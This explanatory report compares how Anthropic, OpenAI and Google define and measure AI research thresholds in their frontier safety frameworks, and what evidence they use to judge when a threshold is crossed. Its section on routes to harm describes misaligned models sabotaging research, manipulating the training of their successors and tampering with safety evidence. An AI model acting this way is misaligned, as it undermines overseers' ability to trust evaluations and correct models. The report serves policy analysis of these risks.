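# AI research thresholds in frontier safety frameworks as a precedent for restricting scientifically capable models

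## What a capability threshold is and why AI research was given one

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it tests its most advanced models for, and what it will do when a model has one of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published one. Each framework centers on a list of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. All three companies have a threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons. They also have thresholds for skill at AI research, meaning the work of designing, training and improving AI models, although it is less obvious why that skill is dangerous.

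### The if-then form

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer promises to take specific precautions with a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one at meaningful help to novices, people with only a basic technical background in the field, in making a known biological or chemical weapon. The help is measured against what the same people could do with the tools of 2021. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must have strong security to protect it from theft, and must have safeguards against misuse working before anyone outside the company can use it.

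Tying safeguards to abilities lets a company act before any harm has happened, because it can test for abilities in advance. The company must first decide which abilities matter. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum set of abilities the model would need. OpenAI applies five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the ability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must be able to measure the ability. The harm must reach that level of severity, be something people could not already cause without frontier AI, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. An ability that meets all five criteria becomes a "Tracked Category" with thresholds attached. One that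 worries OpenAI but fails a criterion becomes a "Research Category", which the company studies further.

The choice of which abilities get a threshold matters because Google treats a model that has reached none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk for further development and release. Other company policies may still apply to such a model, but an ability with no threshold triggers nothing under the framework, however impressive it is.

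### The three documents

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in its ninth version, is the oldest of the three frameworks. The companies use different names for the AI research category. In these names, "R&D" means research and development, and "ML" means machine learning, the technique behind current AI.

| Company | Framework | First version | Current version | Name of the AI research category |
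|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 | Automated R&D in key domains |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2023 | 2, April 2025 | AI Self-improvement |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 | ML R&D |

The companies set these rules themselves. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and covers legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents. In May 2026, OpenAI similarly published a "Frontier Governance Framework" to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European requirements. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

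Anthropic has loosened its promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. The 2026 version lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic declines to commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally, citing a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Google makes a milder version of this argument about security, saying that the levels of protection it recommends will do little for society unless the entire field adopts them. Some of these promises therefore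 bind less tightly than "if the model can do X, the company must do Y" suggests.

OpenAI's document is the one most likely to change soon. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. It did so because an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and because early tests suggested that another upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest threshold for cyberattack ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023, but this understates the April 2025 revision, which created the self-improvement category among other changes. Version 2 still seems to have been in use in November, since OpenAI's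 *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, has the same three tracked categories and the same two levels, High and Critical.

### From self-replication to AI research

Before the companies turned to AI research, they worried about models that could sustain themselves. Anthropic's original policy had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help.

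In October 2024 Anthropic demoted that threshold to a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would now prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, instead of automatically triggering the stronger safeguards. Anthropic explains in the changelog at the back of the policy that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that self-replication at the level it first described did not call for the stronger standard.

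The same rewrite added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic gave two reasons. Such models could bring rapid and unpredictable advances that outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks. They might also serve as an early warning that models would soon be able to automate research in other fields. (The second reason has had much less attention than the first, and it bears directly on whether the idea extends to science in general.)

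OpenAI made nearly the same change exactly six months later. Version 2 of its framework split the original "Model Autonomy" category into three. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while self-replication and the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction became Research Categories. OpenAI argued that self-improvement poses a distinct danger, a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities, and requires different tests from the other two. It judged that the threat models for the other two were not yet mature enough.

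Two companies that had first worried about a model escaping came to worry more about a model being very good at AI research. Such a model can speed up the research without escaping or having goals of its own, because its developer is eager to give it that work.

The category has kept changing since. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress (Anthropic, 2026, version history). Its current policy has a single broader threshold, covering research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google instead merged AI research with misalignment, the problem of models pursuing goals that their developers did not intend, into one risk domain.

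### How skill at AI research could lead to harm

The companies describe three routes, and they weigh them differently.

One concern is that AI progress could outpace oversight. People need time to build tests, run them, interpret the results and put safeguards in place. If AI systems take over much of the research, new abilities may arrive faster than people can do this work. OpenAI warns that its current oversight practices could become insufficient to identify and mitigate new risks, including the risk of losing human control of the system itself. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If AI progress doubles in speed, twice as much changes between reports, and a schedule that was adequate before may no longer be. Google's partial remedy is that it may test more often when the rate of progress reduces its safety margin. But more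 frequent testing does not help much if the tests are out of date, or if nobody yet knows how to build the safeguards that the results show are needed.

The danger can also come from someone other than the developer. A model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Someone who steals a model that is highly skilled at AI research could use it to build other models, including ones with abilities the stolen model lacks. Google argues that, with enough computing power, such an actor could quickly go far beyond every other danger level in its framework. Theft may not be necessary, and Anthropic also considers users who work through its ordinary products, including teams backed by a powerful state.

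Google itself questions how much a thief would gain from stealing a model that merely accelerates research. It expects the gains to come from building models into a company's whole way of working, and a thief who has only the weights would miss much of that. This doubt applies less to a model that can do the work of an entire research team by itself. The condition about computing power matters in both cases, because a small group with a stolen model and a few machines could not train a frontier successor, however capable the model was.

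The remaining route needs no outsider, because a misaligned model doing AI research inside the company could sabotage the work. Anthropic points out that models widely used at an AI company would have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. That opportunity grows as the company hands over more research. If AI systems eventually do much of the analysis behind the company's own risk assessments, Anthropic says reviewers should consider whether a model has tampered with key evidence. Using AI for this analysis would also worsen the oversight problem, because to keep up, people would be relying on the systems under suspicion.

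The right safeguards depend on which of these dangers a company has in mind, and companies have shown some disagreement about this. Google's stated case for stronger security at its AI research thresholds is mostly about what someone who stole a model could do with it. Anthropic took a different view in May 2025, when it decided that its security standard at the time need not cover the most sophisticated insiders. It explained that at the lower of its two AI research levels, the threat generally came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, and did not depend on theft of the weights. Protecting the weights from theft does little to stop sabotage by a system the company is already using. Anthropic's current policy covers both dangers, at a higher level of ability.

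### An ability that does harm through what it leads to

A model can contribute directly to deaths from biological weapons by helping someone make one. Skill at AI research, such as making training runs more efficient, causes harm indirectly, through a later model that can help with weapons, a rival who obtains that model sooner, or a successor that an earlier model has corrupted. Google therefore calls it a "cross-cutting risk factor", or more plainly an enabling capability, because it contributes to several pathways to severe harm.

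The routes above suggest two reasons to set a threshold for AI research now, even if the harm comes only through later abilities that have thresholds of their own. The first is that when progress is fast enough, the test for the later ability may come too late, or the safeguards may not be ready. OpenAI gives this kind of reason for its High threshold, which it treats as a milestone by which it must have made significant progress on the safety and security work that the Critical level will require. The second reason, which seems stronger even to methodical skeptics of early triggers, is that a thief who uses a stolen model to build the next one has made no promise to test it. The successor falls outside the original developer's framework, so the developer's last chance to intervene is before the theft.

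Acting early weakens the link between the trigger and any particular harm. AI research is an awkward fit for OpenAI's own fifth criterion, for example, which requires a harm to be immediate or irremediable. People don't immediately feel a speed-up in research as a harm, so OpenAI has to rely on the second condition and calls the risk "potentially irremediable".

General scientific ability, meaning research skills that carry across fields, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting results, is an enabler in much the same sense. A model that has it might speed up the development of a new drug, a new pathogen or a better AI model. The companies have all come close to saying this. Google lists "scientific understanding" among the cross-cutting capabilities that its risk assessments must examine, alongside reasoning and tool use, but sets no threshold for it. OpenAI wrote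 in 2025 that it was on the cusp of systems that "can do new science" and gave this as one reason it would need reliable safeguards, but it has no category for science as such. Anthropic goes furthest, with a threshold for automated research that formally extends to energy, robotics and weapons development. In practice, it tests only for AI research, because that field probably suits current models best, is easier to assess, and could by itself make all the other threats develop very quickly.

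That last reason sets AI research apart from other sciences, because a model that is good at AI research can help build one that is better at it. A model that speeds up materials science does not improve its own skill at materials science by doing so. The fear that progress will outrun oversight depends heavily on this feedback loop. The fear of theft depends on it much less, if at all, since a stolen model with broad scientific skill could be useful to a weapons program that never trains another model. Sabotage falls in between. A misaligned model could corrupt a drug trial, but that would not give it a hand in training its successors. Whether general scientific ability should also trigger safeguards therefore depends partly on which of these dangers the AI research thresholds are meant to address.

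## How the three companies define the threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set different thresholds for AI research, using two kinds of definition. A substitution definition is met when a model could do the work of the company's research staff, and an acceleration definition is met when AI progress has become faster. Either can be met without the other, although a model that can replace researchers would probably speed up research.

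The table paraphrases the current definitions closely. Anthropic has one threshold, which its models can reach in two ways. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and either of two indicators is enough for Critical. Google has two separate levels.

| Threshold | What must be true | Compared with | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first test | Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Its own research staff | Substitution |
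| Anthropic, second test | It observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and further acceleration seems likely | The pace it would expect without significant AI help, and the fastest extended pace it saw before AI helped significantly | Acceleration |
| OpenAI, High | The model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Mixed |
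| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | The model is a superhuman research-scientist agent | Human research scientists | Substitution |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | The model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time, sustainably for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Acceleration |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | People have used the model to accelerate AI development, and AI progress has sped up substantially as a result | Historical rates | Acceleration |
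| Google, automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost | Google's own teams | Substitution |

### Could the model do the staff's work?

Anthropic's substitution test depends on whether models could replace its researchers, so the company could cross the threshold without replacing anyone. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work would count even if they cost $4 billion. They would probably not count at Google, where the costs must be "approximately comparable". Under any cost limit, a model can cross the threshold without becoming more capable, because it gets cheaper to run.

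Google's phrase "any team of researchers" is ambiguous. It most naturally means that the model must be able to do the work of every team, but it could also mean that one team is enough, which would be a much lower bar. Even the stricter reading considers each team separately, whereas Anthropic's test covers the whole research staff, including the work of fitting many projects together.

OpenAI describes its Critical level as recursive self-improvement, which it explains as fully automated AI research and development. The leading indicator, or early sign, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor, to carry out long tasks on its own. OpenAI does not define "superhuman", which could mean better than a typical OpenAI scientist or better than the best scientist in the world. Research also requires several skills, and a model might write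 experimental code faster than any person but have mediocre judgment about which experiments to run. There is no cost limit, so in principle a superhuman agent would count even if each experiment were extremely expensive.

Substitution definitions have the advantage of describing the model itself, so a company can at least try to judge what a model could do before putting it to work. They also suit the risk of theft, since a thief would get the weights but not the researchers.

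Their main weakness is the word "fully". If models did nine tenths of a company's research almost instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would finish about ten times faster, but the company would still not meet a test of full replacement. Progress might continue at that pace for a long time before models could do the last tenth.

The opposite error is also possible. If a company's progress is limited by computing power for experiments, replacing every researcher with an equally good model would barely change the pace. A substitution test would show a large change that a measure of the rate of progress would miss.

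### Is progress faster?

Google's acceleration level requires that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", so a new model that nobody has used yet cannot have reached it, however capable it is. The definition does not give a number for "substantially" or dates for "historical rates".

Anthropic's version is more specific and can apply earlier, because expecting a doubling is enough. The doubling must plausibly come in large part from automating research or engineering, rather than from more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity. Anthropic is slightly inconsistent about how strong the evidence must be. Its summary of the test requires a "likely" link between the speed-up and automation, while the detailed version requires only a "plausible" one, which a well-founded suspicion would satisfy.

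OpenAI's lagging indicator requires the largest speedup, a generational model improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3 compressed to four weeks, which implies a 2024 baseline of about twenty weeks. The faster pace must also be sustainable for several months. This protects against a false alarm from one lucky release, but it delays the warning, since three months at five times the 2024 pace yields fifteen months' worth of progress. "Generation" is also imprecise, because developers decide for themselves when a model is different enough to deserve a new name.

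Definitions based on acceleration suit the concern that progress will outpace oversight, but they suit the other dangers less well. A stolen model could be extremely useful to the thief even if a shortage of chips had kept its developer from speeding up research at all. A misaligned model can also corrupt research that proceeds at an ordinary speed.

Neither kind of definition captures the risk of sabotage well, because models have more opportunity for it as a company delegates more work to them. A company in a hurry could delegate a lot of work to models that are not good enough to replace its staff and do not speed up its progress.

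OpenAI's High level uses a mid-career engineer as its unit, but it measures how much more productive existing researchers become, rather than how many of them a model replaces. The fixed 2024 baseline is sensible because if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, a long series of small gains might never add up to crossing the threshold. The drawback is that OpenAI has to reconstruct how productive its researchers were in 2024, which is further in the past with every release.

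### Why doubled progress means 81×

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate does much more than double a year's gains. Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power for training and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, needing only a third of the computing power for the same performance. Together these give an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9, meaning that the resulting model is about as good as one trained with 9 times the computing power and the old algorithms.

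Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two baseline years of progress into one. If effective computing power grows ninefold in a baseline year, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the rate. An 18-fold gain in a year is twice the baseline gain but only about 1.3 times the baseline rate. In general, if a baseline year multiplies effective computing power by *b*, a year at *s* times the baseline rate multiplies it by *b* to the power *s*.

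Anthropic adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the resulting progress. If AI tools made every researcher twice as productive and, generously, this doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, then by Anthropic's own numbers algorithms would improve 9-fold in the year instead of 3-fold. Computing power would still grow 3-fold, because the supply of chips and data centers would not have changed. The total would be 27×, which is one and a half times the baseline rate and well short of the threshold.

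To reach 81× with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, or three times as fast as usual. The researchers would probably have to become more than three times as productive for that, because they would have to test their extra ideas with the same supply of computing power.

This also separates Anthropic's threshold from OpenAI's High level, which is about productivity. A model that gives every researcher a good assistant could reach High without coming close to doubling the overall rate of progress.

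### A company at 2.2 times the baseline

A hypothetical company's AI progress runs at 2.2 times the baseline, so it makes a normal year's progress in five and a half months. Using Anthropic's illustrative numbers, its effective scaleup is about 126× a year. The company's own models caused the speed-up, and it expects them to cause more. People still direct the research in every team, and the models could not do the work without them. To keep the comparison simple, this example assumes that the pace in 2024, the fastest pace of earlier years and the pace the company would manage today without AI are all the same.

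| Threshold | Crossed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | No | The models still need the staff |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Yes | 2.2 is more than 2, and automation is the cause |
| OpenAI, High | Almost certainly | Algorithms must be improving at about 3.4 times the usual rate, more than one assistant per researcher would explain |
| OpenAI, Critical, superhuman agent | Probably not | The models depend on people to direct the research |
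| OpenAI, Critical, one fifth of the time | No | A generation that took 20 weeks now takes about 9, not 4 |
| Google, acceleration | Very probably | Most people would call a pace of 2.2 times the historical rate a substantial acceleration |
| Google, automation | No | Every team still needs its people |

So the same company has crossed Anthropic's only AI research threshold, but only the lower of the two levels at OpenAI and at Google. OpenAI's higher level, Critical, is much further away. A full year at five times the baseline rate would be an effective scaleup of 9 to the fifth power, or roughly 59,000×, compared with Anthropic's 81×. This conversion is rough because OpenAI counts model generations, not effective computing power. OpenAI's framework has no level between the two.

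Suppose instead that AI research has been getting harder, so that the company's progress would have dropped to 45 percent of its old pace without AI but holds steady with it. Progress is again about 2.2 times what it would be without AI, but it is no faster than before.

This company has not reached Google's acceleration level, because its progress has not accelerated from historical rates. It is also far from OpenAI's Critical level, which involves making equivalent progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's High level might still apply, because it concerns how much help researchers get, not how much faster they progress as a result. The company would have met the numerical comparison in the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, but it does not meet the one in the July version.

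### How Anthropic reworded its threshold

The July change was the latest of several. Anthropic has kept the idea of a dramatic acceleration since 2024 but has changed almost everything else in the definition.

| Version | Substitution test | Acceleration test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.0, October 2024 | One entry-level researcher who works remotely | "Dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling; either test is enough |
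| Anthropic, 2.1, March 2025, and Anthropic, 2.2, May 2025 | The same, now a separate lower level called AI R&D-4 | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year, now a separate upper level called AI R&D-5 |
| Anthropic, 3.0, February 2026 | None | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Anthropic, 3.1, April 2026 | The entire research staff, within five times the cost | Double the rate expected without significant AI help, plausibly because of automation; the trend could lead to more acceleration |
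| Anthropic, 3.4, July 2026 | Unchanged | Double that rate and also double the fastest extended past rate; more acceleration seems likely |

The 2025 versions used larger numbers. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements made after a model's main training run. The factor of 3 was an informal guess. Two years of growth at that rate in a single year would be 35 squared, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000×. Both 1,000× and 81× express a doubled rate, so the smaller figure does not drastically lower the threshold. Its 9× baseline is only an illustration and has no factor for improvements after the main training run.

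A more important difference is that the detailed 2025 criterion did not specify what had to cause the growth. Anthropic only had to observe or project the required growth in "the world's most capable model", whoever had built it. Growth that came entirely from an enormous purchase of chips could have met the criterion, although the threshold's headline was about a model's ability to cause acceleration.

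Version 3.0 again based the test on what a model could do and removed the reference to an entry-level researcher. Its brief wording caused confusion, and readers pointed out that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic replied in April that it meant the rate of improvement. Based on the numbers above, the productivity reading would have set the threshold at about one and a half times the baseline rate, or lower.

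The April edit also brought back a substitution test, at the level of the whole research staff, added the condition about causes, and replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with an estimate of how fast progress would be now without AI. Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy. It repeated that assessment in the policy's changelog but conceded, more accurately, that the new definition "involves some substantive changes".

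Under the new baseline, if Anthropic compared its progress only with a world without AI tools, a steady or even slowing pace could count as dramatic acceleration. In July Anthropic decided that such a pace would not count. It reasoned that the threshold exists to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that if the slowdown from other causes kept canceling out the gains from AI, one should expect the trend to continue rather than take off. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning it is hard to turn into something one can check.

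The edit adds a requirement that progress be twice as fast as the best past pace sustained for at least three model generations, so a brief past spurt cannot raise the required pace. It also requires that continuing the trend be "likely" to bring further acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

### Refinement, or a line that moves

There is a good case that these changes are honest refinements. Anthropic published each one, usually with a reason, and the reasons address real defects, such as the ambiguous 2018–2024 wording. The July ruling follows from the fear that progress will outrun oversight, since a steady pace gives evaluators as much time as they had before. Not every edit made the threshold harder to reach. The April edit added a second way to cross it, with a generous cost limit, and the condition about causes requires only a plausible link.

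Anthropic also never promised to keep the wording fixed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the February rewrite by someone at the company, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post acknowledges that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was making commitments it could not later abandon.

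The less charitable reading rests on timing, since Anthropic raised the threshold a long way just as it was becoming hard to say that models were below it. On February 10, 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy came into force without that threshold. Anthropic brought back a substitution test in April, but the test was now whether a model could substitute for the company's entire research staff, not for one junior researcher.

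The move matters because such thresholds once came with a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, also notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on frameworks like this one. If a developer can redraw a threshold when its models get close, a law that uses the developer's threshold has the same weakness.

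Before dropping AI R&D-4, however, Anthropic had already begun writing the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing this threshold would have required, because it no longer wanted to rely on its own judgment that its models were below it. Part of the old threshold's purpose also survives in version 3.0, which has a separate threshold for AI systems with high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Systems meet that threshold if they are heavily relied on, have extensive access and have only a "moderate" capacity for autonomous action, so a model could reach it long before it could replace a research department.

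The current policy no longer includes an early warning about research skill as such. It has no threshold between ordinary usefulness and either replacing the whole staff or doubling the pace of the field. Anthropic seems aware of the gap, since it says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it has not added one.

The July ruling is harder to defend against concerns other than oversight. At the company where AI only keeps the pace of progress steady, more than half of all progress depends on AI systems. A misaligned model there would have many opportunities to interfere, and a thief would gain something very valuable. Anthropic's sabotage threshold would probably cover the misaligned model. Within the AI research threshold, only the substitution test would cover the risk of theft, and the company might not meet that test for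 years.

On balance, the individual edits look like attempts to state something difficult more precisely, but the removal of the entry-level threshold looks like a retreat, even if Anthropic had decent reasons for it. One check would be to keep assessing new models under both the old and new wording and publish both results, so that readers could see whether a revision had changed any result.

The other two companies have not faced the same suspicion. Google still uses the two definitions it used in September 2025, and OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025. But both companies can move their thresholds without changing the wording. Google can decide that a given speed-up is not yet "substantial", and OpenAI can decide that a given agent is not yet "superhuman". Anthropic's revisions are easy to criticize partly because its definition is specific enough for outsiders to see when it changes.

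## How a company decides that the threshold has been crossed

No single measurement shows whether models could replace a company's research staff, or whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. A company has to infer this from its models' scores on research tasks, its employees' own estimates, how much work those employees produce, and how fast its models are improving overall. This evidence is indirect, and people can interpret it differently. In the first ten days of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it might soon cross its threshold, and a researcher outside the company argued that it already had. Anthropic then decided that it had crossed the threshold, but for a different reason.

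### Tests of research engineering

The easiest evidence to gather comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark of research engineering might include tasks such as making a training program run faster or finding out why a model has stopped learning during training. Low scores are informative because a model that fails at tasks an engineer finishes in an afternoon cannot do the work of the whole engineering staff.

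High scores are harder to interpret. As the newsletter Understanding AI points out, most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, and a lot of real work is not. A researcher who spends three weeks establishing that a line of work is hopeless has done something useful, but that would be hard to score.

Tests can also become too easy to measure a model's ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate only works if the model fails some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to tell how much better it was than its predecessors, or whether the apparent speedup in progress during those months was real. Anthropic had already met the same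 problem with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, the company reported in that model's system card that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, meaning that the model scored near the maximum.

Benchmarks can therefore rule out a threshold while models are weak. They can't show that a strong model has crossed one.

### What the staff report

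A company can also ask its researchers how much the models help. In the Opus 4.5 card, the heaviest users reported a median speed-up of 2× and a mean above 3×. wunan suspected these numbers were inflated, but also noticed that Anthropic offered very little other evidence against an imminent acceleration.

Anthropic relied on a staff survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and concluded that the survey was little evidence about the risk. It criticized the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from after the model's release, such as its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus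 4.6 had automated a field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the rest of Anthropic's case relied heavily on internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. The public saw only summaries of those.

Even a larger and better-worded survey would depend on what people mean by a speed-up. In its own survey, METR (2026) separated speed (how much less time a task takes) from value (how much more a person gets done that their team or managers would care about). Suppose a researcher uses a model to build an elaborate chart viewer in an hour instead of two days. The task takes far less time, but the researcher would never have built the viewer without the model and might not have missed it, so the gain in value may be small.

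Controlled experiments avoid relying on self-reports by having developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. But METR (2026) reported in February that developers had become so used to AI that they kept some tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them by hand. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so such experiments are likely to understate the gain, while surveys are likely to overstate it.

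### What the staff produce

Output is easier to count. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase in code implies about productivity. Suppose that a researcher spends half their time writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and that every project needs the two in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase doesn't fit these assumptions, so researchers must be using far more code per project than before, presumably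 because the extra code is useful. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and found that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried.

The argument depends heavily on that assumption, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. One reader replied with a counterexample from product development. The reader's team could test many more ideas because testing had become easier, but it found good ones about as often as before.

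Even with a reliable estimate of researchers' productivity, a company would have to convert it into a rate of progress, which rises much less than productivity does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as usual for overall progress to double. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Doubling that speed takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.

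Cotra then adjusts the figure upward, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner and the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimates a speed-up for researchers of very roughly 10×, close to the 12× that Anthropic staff had informally reported. The agreement supports her estimate only weakly, because such reports are unreliable and the estimate relies on many round numbers.

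### The slope of a capability index

A company can measure how fast models are improving without relying on its researchers. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and gives each model a single score. The slope of these scores over time, in points per year, measures the rate of progress. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, which also covers its unreleased models.

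This is the most direct evidence available for a threshold defined by acceleration, but it has weaknesses too. "Twice as fast" means something only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point at the bottom. The slope also becomes clear only after several models have come out, by which time the acceleration is months old. Nor does the slope show what caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented this new technique without help from AI.

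### Why Google looks at its own progress

For most dangerous abilities, a developer has to guess what a determined outsider could get its model to do with more time, better tools or a cleverer approach. Google DeepMind argues that AI research is different because no outsider is likely to try harder at it than Google does. If Google's own researchers can't use a model to speed up their work substantially, outsiders probably can't either. The company can therefore test a model by seeing how much it speeds up Google's ordinary research.

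Google's argument is sensible, but it only helps if the company notices when its work speeds up. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a stock-market filing from November 2 in which Anthropic addressed this problem. In the filing's risk section, Anthropic disclosed that it had in the past failed to promptly recognize a large increase in its pace of research, and that it might again discover one only afterward. Google's argument also covers only what people have already managed to do with a model, so it is less reassuring about a model that is a week old.

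### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure such an acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside the company. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, along with internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models, mainly for analyzing data.

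Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results, which come with several ranges, all relative to the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks | About 2 times the earlier pace; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
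| Slope of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same slope under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same slope with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration that is due to AI | A majority, perhaps 80 percent |

The confidence interval covers only statistical noise in the index. The wider range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgment, which takes into account everything else it saw. News reports dropped some of the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Its opening summary did not mention well-specified tasks, although METR is unsure how far the result carries over to less tidy work.

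METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later improvement look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, but thought that something other than AI had probably helped start it in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's other test, full replacement of the research staff, was therefore still some way from being met.

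Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible and awkward to object to, since a detailed public account of how to speed up AI research would make the underlying problem worse. But the public has to trust METR's judgment, and METR itself said that this was less than ideal.

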